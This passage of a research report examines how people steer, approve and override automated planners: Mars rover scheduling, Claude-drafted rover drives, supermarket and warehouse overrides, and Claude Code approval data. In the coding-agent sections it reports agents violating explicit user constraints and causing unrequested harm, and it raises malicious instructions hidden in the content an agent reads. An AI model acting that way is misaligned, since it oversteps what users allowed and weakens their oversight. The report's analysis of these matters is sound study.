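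Some rules do not fit the formula. For example, the rover must not move its arm while driving, but it can do either first. The planner has to pick an order, which it enforces like any other constraint. If it puts the drive first and an operator drags the drive later, the arm work moves later too. Ordinary moves like this always preserve the planner's order. To reverse it, the operator needs a different command, the "super-move", which suspends the planner's ordering decisions until the move is complete.

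After any change, the software kept the rest of the plan as close as possible to the operator's previous version. Operators could therefore also sketch rough times for activities not yet in the plan and ask the software to complete it. Such a sketch would count as origination, but Bresina and colleagues mention it as a reason for the design and do not report how often operators made one.

### Plan everything, or a few requests at a time

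MAPGEN offered several degrees of automation.

| Command | What the operator supplies | What the software does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan all | The full set of requests, with priorities | Decides which requests fit and places them | Rare |
| Plan selected goals | The next few requests to add | Finds valid places for them in the existing plan | Often |
| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | Searches for a valid time near the one chosen | Not stated |

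The fully automatic command produced plans with close to the greatest possible number of observations. Its search dropped an activity once the effort exceeded a limit set by the activity's priority. Operators rarely used the command, for two reasons. Its plans had no structure that a person could easily follow, so they were hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also often went against preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing.

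Adding requests a few at a time let operators understand and adjust the plan as it grew and have a complete plan ready at almost any moment. Yet Bresina and colleagues say that repeatedly adding requests this way led to a result similar to full automatic planning. If so, the operators' refusal to use "plan all" affected their understanding of the plan more than its contents. Similarly, the factory schedulers who deleted the software's schedule every morning may have rebuilt much of it.

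The operators contributed most clearly by deciding which requests to add to the plan first, which mattered because early requests used up time and power that later ones needed. In this report's terms, this is steering. The scientists had requested the observations before the software was involved.

### A mission as evidence

The only figure for MAPGEN's benefit is an estimate. In a 2004 release carried by SpaceNews, project leader Kanna Rajan and his team said that mission personnel put the increase in science at between 20% and 40%. Development had taken three years and cost $3.25 million. The release does not include the method behind the estimate or a definition of what counted as science. Even without a rover whose team planned by hand, JPL could have made a fair comparison on the ground by giving operators the requests from, say, 20 past sols and having them plan with only the old editor.

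Bresina and colleagues built MAPGEN, so they had a reason to present it favourably. This makes it more believable when they report that users avoided "plan all", its most advanced function. The users were trained specialists with little time, planning for two irreplaceable machines, and had good reason to accept a good plan at the press of a button. Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, report that MAPGEN was still in use after more than two years, much longer than any of the laboratory studies lasted. As with McKay and Wiers's factory system, this shows mainly that people found the tool worth keeping.

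### What operators could not say or ask

MAPGEN's builders learned most clearly that operators needed explanations, especially of why an activity would not fit. The software could display a minimal set of constraints that could not all hold at once. Operators found this useful when editing constraints, but when they were building a plan the set could contain hundreds of items, and only the developers consulted it, to find bugs. Bresina and colleagues later worked on summaries typically a tenth as long, which would still leave dozens of items to read under time pressure.

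Operators also had no good way to express a preference. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for them to be as far apart as possible. An operator could get a similar effect by repeatedly tightening and loosening the limits, which took too long.

Some operators wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. MAPGEN did not allow this because its constrained moves depended on a valid plan. The team designed a way to switch rules off but never had the chance to build it. McKay and Wiers wanted factory software to accept schedules that broke its rules because the database could be wrong. The case for forbidding invalid plans is stronger on a rover, but a person may still need to pass through one to reach a better valid plan. People guiding tabu search did something similar when they deliberately made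 a route worse to reach a better one.

The Perseverance rover landed in February 2021. Its ground scheduler, Copilot, came with a companion tool, Crosscheck, for explaining the schedules. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), Crosscheck shows why an activity failed to fit and suggests which constraints to relax. Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) considered users' trust crucial because earlier rover missions had made little use of automated scheduling. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March 2021 the scheduler was automatically setting the rover's sleep times and the heating of its parts.

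When an operator relaxes a constraint, Crosscheck may have suggested that constraint, so it is harder to assign credit between the operator and the software. The spreadsheet agent's questions caused the same problem.

### When the schedule changes on Mars

Operators who fix every start time in advance have to allow for activities that run long. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that rover teams therefore relied on cautious estimates and tightly constrained schedules. The rover sat idle if an activity finished early.

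On 5 October 2023, Perseverance began using On Board Planner, which revises the schedule on the rover. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how it works. The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, and when one ends much earlier or later than expected. It places activities one at a time and never reconsiders an earlier placement, because the rover's computer has about a fiftieth of a modern phone's processing power. Between runs, a simpler program moves activities slightly earlier or later. If the work finishes early, the rover can go back to sleep to save energy.

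By December 2025, the planner had handled more than 400 plans and 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*). *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports significantly less idle time, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%.

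People still choose the activities and set limits on them, but they now approve a range of possible schedules instead of the exact one the rover follows. The planner ran about 16 times per sol on average, and as many as 55 times.

Reich and Chien also mention a diagnostic tool that engineers use to find out why the planner did something. It reruns the planner from the conditions recorded on Mars. Engineers could also use it to rerun a sol without one of the operators' constraints and see what changed. None of these accounts reports such a test or counts how often operators changed what the ground scheduler proposed.

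### Choosing where to drive

Route planning is a separate problem, and people have kept more of that work. Rover planners, also called drivers, choose waypoints, and Perseverance's AutoNav system steers between them. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) says the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain over more than 90% of its distance.

According to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Perseverance covered about 75% of its distance up to December 2025 in the mode that lets it steer around obstacles, and 23% simply following the path sent from Earth. The rover therefore did not choose its own path 90% of the time. It can map the terrain in either mode. Even when it steers for itself, it has to avoid keep-out zones that the drivers have marked.

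Maimone and colleagues also describe drivers devising a new approach. In autumn 2024, the rover was climbing a hill on the way out of Jezero Crater, and the planned route up the middle was much more slippery than it looked. Drives kept stopping early. The drivers noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and guessed that the ground there would be firmer. They got the rover across by driving it sideways along the slope and sometimes backwards, and it reached the top. The drivers clearly originated this approach, though people had also made the plan it replaced.

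### Two drives with waypoints from Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints drafted by Claude, an Anthropic language model that can also analyse images. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the process.

JPL's engineers gave Claude images from orbit, data on the ground's slope, and material from their years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments. It reviewed and revised its waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246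 on the second.

Anthropic reports that the drivers made minor changes to Claude's route, and gives one example. At a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, they divided the route more finely than Claude had. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, let them see the ripples more clearly. JPL writes in its summary that the AI made the route "without the input of human route planners", but that describes the first draft at most. JPL also says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic's account is more specific on this point.

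The drivers seem to have contributed little, judging by the number of changes they made. But the one change on record concerned sand, which can strand a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. There is no claim in either account that Claude's original waypoints would have been dangerous there.

The example is also relevant to a question the flight-planning experiment left open, since no group in that experiment had both a computer's suggestion and a closer view of the risky junction. The rover drivers had both a draft and a closer view, and they changed the draft where the closer view gave them more information. But this was one edit by experts who knew they were testing a new system, so it does not show that drivers would check the hundredth draft as carefully.

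Credit for the route is harder to assign. The engineers supplied the driving knowledge Claude used, which raises the same problem as Veloso and Mulvehill's store of old plans. Neither account says who chose the destinations, how many waypoints the drivers moved, or whether any driver had sketched a route before seeing Claude's. Without such a sketch, the drivers' agreement with most of the draft is as hard to interpret as the pilots' was.

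The rover's safe arrival does not prove that the AI's waypoints were all well placed. JPL's reconstruction of the second drive shows that the rover evaluated several possible paths as it went, so its own navigation could have made up for some poorly placed waypoints. NASA published a map of that drive showing the AI-planned and actual routes. Differences between them could come from the drivers' edits or the rover's steering, and the map alone does not show which.

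Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve route-planning time. This forecast comes from two drives, and Anthropic does not say whether it counts the time spent preparing the model's material or reviewing its drafts. A better test would have one driver plan a route from scratch and another start from Claude's draft route over the same terrain. JPL could run both routes through its simulator and record how long each driver took.

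In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing Perseverance's routes. Two months later, JPL still said that rover planners on Earth chose the waypoints.

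## What large-scale usage records show about overrides and approvals

Accounts of rover planning describe a few decisions in detail, whereas shops, warehouses and software companies log thousands or even millions of decisions but record little about each one. A typical log contains the machine's recommendation, what the person did, and sometimes the outcome, such as the day's sales. It rarely contains the alternative the person had in mind.

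Suppose a program proposes 40 crates of milk for Friday and the store manager orders 30. The manager may be planning to get the other ten on Thursday, when more staff are in, or may just feel that 40 is a lot. Either way, the log shows the smaller order but not the reason for it. If the manager considers a different order but keeps the 40, the log has no record of the alternative.

### Supermarket orders

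*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) analysed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. A program proposed the orders, and store managers could change them. The managers consistently brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones.

The program minimised costs but left out the cost of handling goods inside the store. The managers apparently took this work into account, along with the extra sales that fuller shelves might bring. Their changes also varied with features of the products, such as case size relative to average demand and the amount of shelf space.

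Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the program's proposals accordingly. The managers had been spreading out the handling work, an aim the designers had missed, and the method spread it more evenly than they had, with about the same amount of stock. If the chain adopted such a method, managers would have less reason to change orders, and the log would show fewer overrides even though the plans contained more of the managers' knowledge.

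Managers' changes can also do harm. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a later study of perishable goods at an upmarket European chain, managers left 79% of 11,343 proposed orders unchanged. Whether they changed an order depended partly on whether the item had recently sold out.

| What people did with the proposal | No stockout in the past week (9,361 proposals) | Stockout in the past week (1,982 proposals) |
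|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Ordered less | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Ordered more | 6.1% | 3.5% |

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* uses censorship bias, which means treating sales as if they were demand, to explain why managers order less of a product that has just run out. In an invented example, a shop sells its last 20 boxes of raspberries at noon. The program projects the morning's pace over the whole day and proposes ordering 35. The manager remembers selling 20, thinks 35 is excessive, and cuts the order, so the shop runs out again.

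The study found that anchoring, here the habit of judging a proposal by the size of past orders, was a stronger predictor of lowered orders. But orders that people lowered after a stockout were more likely to cause another stockout. In a simulation with further data, blocking only those changes reduced stockouts and added little to the cost of holding stock.

### Packers who reach for a bigger box

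In the Chinese online retailer Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm prescribes which items go in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's slides on the study, about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing time rose by about 50%. Awkward items may account for some of the extra time, since packers are most likely to switch boxes when packing them.

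Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for departing from the prescription. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't, for example that a soft toy will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the prescription exactly. Nine items may fit a box in only one arrangement, and a packer who can't find it in a few seconds will take a bigger box. (Both examples are invented.)

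The researchers redesigned the algorithm to use machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to larger boxes, and to adjust the prescription for those packages in advance. In a two-week test in August and September 2018, orders went at random to the old or the new algorithm. The test covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary of the same work by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues.

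Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Because the assignment was random, the redesign almost certainly caused both changes.

The rate fell because the algorithm's prescriptions were now closer to what workers would have done anyway, presumably because it prescribed a larger box from the start. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that workers had become more obedient. Under the old algorithm, workers did not move about 70% of the targeted packages to a larger box, so a blanket adjustment would use more cardboard on some packages that would have fitted the original box.

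### What an override rate and an average result can hide

A hypothetical example shows why such figures are hard to interpret. A company's program proposes 1,000 stock orders a week, and the staff follow 900 and change 100.

The override rate is 10%, but it does not show how carefully the staff checked the 900 orders they accepted. The log would be the same whether they had checked every order and all were sound, or 200 were poor and nobody noticed. To tell these cases apart, the company could ask an expert to check a sample of the accepted orders, or insert a few that it knows are bad and count how many the staff catch.

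Now suppose that the 900 accepted orders earn an average of €10 each and the 100 changed ones earn €6. The staff changed orders when something was wrong, such as a closed road or a cancelled festival, and in those cases the program's own orders would have earned only €3 each. The staff therefore gained €3 on each order they changed, and a ban on overrides would cost the company €300 a week. The log omits the €3 the program's orders would have earned because nobody placed them, so comparing the averages in the log makes overriding seem to cost €4 an order.

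Overrides could also look better than they were if staff mostly changed orders for popular products that would have sold well anyway.

Even a correct average can support the wrong policy. Suppose that 70 of the 100 changes gained €6 each and the other 30 lost €4 each. The total is a gain of €300, but a rule that blocked only the 30 bad changes would add another €120. The supermarket researchers looked for such a rule by simulating a block on cuts after a stockout. They also used statistical models to account for people choosing when to intervene. These models depend on assumptions about those choices that a randomised experiment can largely avoid.

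### Overruling the merchants at random

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool recommended removing certain parts from certain stores, and merchants could override it to keep them. For each part, the retailer randomly selected about 15% of the stores to follow the tool regardless of what the merchants wanted. In the other stores, the merchants' decisions stood.

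The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced profits on mature and declining ones.

The tool has little sales history for a new part, and a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when it needs repairs. For an old part, the tool has years of data, and a merchant who keeps the part in stock may be relying on memories of when it sold better. This explanation is plausible, but the profit figures do not test it.

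Banning overrides entirely would have raised this retailer's profits, but it would also have blocked the merchants' good decisions about newer products. At a company with more new products, overrides might have raised profits overall, so the 5.77% is a poor guide to their effect elsewhere. The figure also covers only decisions to keep or drop a part, which left the merchants little room to propose anything of their own.

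Pricing studies have had mixed results as well. The supermarket study's literature review cites an estimate by Phillips and colleagues that salespeople raised profits when they adjusted the list prices of car loans. It also cites *Believing in Analytics*, in which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that revenue fell when users at a fashion retailer departed from recommended prices.

### Approving a command and approving a plan

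Coding agents generate far more approvals than a store's ordering system. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings had the agent ask permission before taking an action such as running a command. It could also draft a plan for the whole task and ask the user to approve it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. Because one plan can lead to dozens of commands, a single approval rate for "AI agents" would mostly reflect the permission prompts. A user who allows the agent to run a test does not necessarily agree with its approach to the problem.

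The 39% rejection rate is the best large-scale evidence that people do not approve plans automatically. However, a rejection does not show that the user proposed an alternative. The user may have wanted a different approach, a small correction or more detail, and Anthropic does not report how often each happened. People who ask the agent to draft a plan first may also be the most interested in discussing it, so users in general might reject fewer plans.

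Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't establish this. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who read every command and stopped only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of them.

A controlled test gives much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a special environment, and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

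The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most permission prompts in its product with the automatic check. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. Willison (2026), a software developer who commented on the announcement, agrees that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe, but he wants more independent confirmation that the automatic check can resist malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

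Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users may have kept manual approval because they were working on riskier systems, in which case the difference would not show how much harm the check prevented.

Users approve finished work when they merge code changes proposed by an agent. Cursor's *Insights Lab*, which publishes usage data from the Cursor coding tool, reports that the share of proposed changes that users merged in June 2026 fell from 67% after the shortest conversations to 59% after the longest. Difficult tasks probably lead to longer conversations, so the drop doesn't show that discussion made the code worse.

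### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people supervised Claude Code as they used it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Over a similar range, users interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns for those with about ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Anthropic's explanation is that newer users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when they see a problem.

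That is a reasonable reading, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. They also used the tool unusually heavily, and may have differed from other users from the start. The data covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

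The reasons users interrupt an agent are more informative about planning than how often they do it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and changed the requirements partway through in 5%. A correction may propose a new approach or just name the right file.

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a 2025 study of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar. Developers with one standard deviation more work experience were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send planning messages before asking for code. Users who planned first also accepted more of the agent's output, perhaps because it already followed their ideas. The trade publication LeadDev adds that nearly two-thirds of users' first messages asked the agent to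 write code, while some of the others asked for a plan.

Automatic approval has become a less reliable sign of trust. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default on most individual and team plans, so users may now run sessions without manual approvals only because they never opened the settings.

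Cursor has made a similar check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 5% to 9%, which is the share of turns in which the user stopped the software.

### Logs from outside the companies

*SWE-chat*, an independent study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user messages, from developers who share their sessions publicly. These open-source developers chose to install a logging tool, so the sample leans towards early adopters.

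In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. After about 46% of messages, they corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure. Users interrupted or objected in one of these ways about half the time, so a record of only approvals and interruptions would miss most of their objections.

Baumann and colleagues also disagree with Anthropic about whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while in Baumann and colleagues' independent logs the agent asked in only about 3% of turns. The two samples cover different people and periods, so both findings may be right.

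It is unclear how much of the pushback introduced a new approach. "The test still fails" and "use a queue instead" would both count as pushback, although only the second proposes anything. The most common type of user was what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent's output in detail while keeping the same goal. Users who changed the goal midway accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. The researchers used a language model to assign these types, after comparing its judgements with those of human experts.

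The logs also link each session to the code the developer finally kept. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote survived, and people deleted most of the rest. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, 65.0% survived. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The invented company's 900 accepted orders are ambiguous in the same way.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a breakdown. In 38% of these, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, for example by turning a small database change into a full migration. The developers' instructions had failed to steer the agent, much as people's requests for a different route had failed when TRAINS misheard them.

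In another 27% of episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. Nearly half of these misreadings happened because the request left out something important, such as whether "pagination" meant numbered pages or endless scrolling. If the agent had guessed right in these cases, the developer's only recorded contribution would have been the original request.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see every override, because a developer can discard or rewrite the agent's work without objecting in the chat. SWE-chat can catch some of these cases by comparing the agent's code with the final version, but the comparison does not show why the developer changed it. Factory records similarly do not show why a scheduler entered a false due date.

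### Who decides what to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest attempt to separate human contributions from the machine's, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

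On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Similarly, officers using CADET sketched an outline that the program then expanded. A message from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a message from a novice.

The 70% combines setting the goal with choosing the approach, so it doesn't measure how often users came up with the ideas in a plan. Suppose a user asks for a faster web page, Claude suggests either storing copies of the data or shrinking the images, and the user picks the images. The user might get credit for both planning decisions, even though Claude came up with both approaches. This probably happens often, because in Anthropic's earlier study the most common reason Claude stopped, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

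These transcripts often contain the alternatives, unlike a log of store orders, because the user and the agent type them out. A classifier could identify who first mentioned each approach, whether the user had asked for suggestions, and which approach the agent followed.
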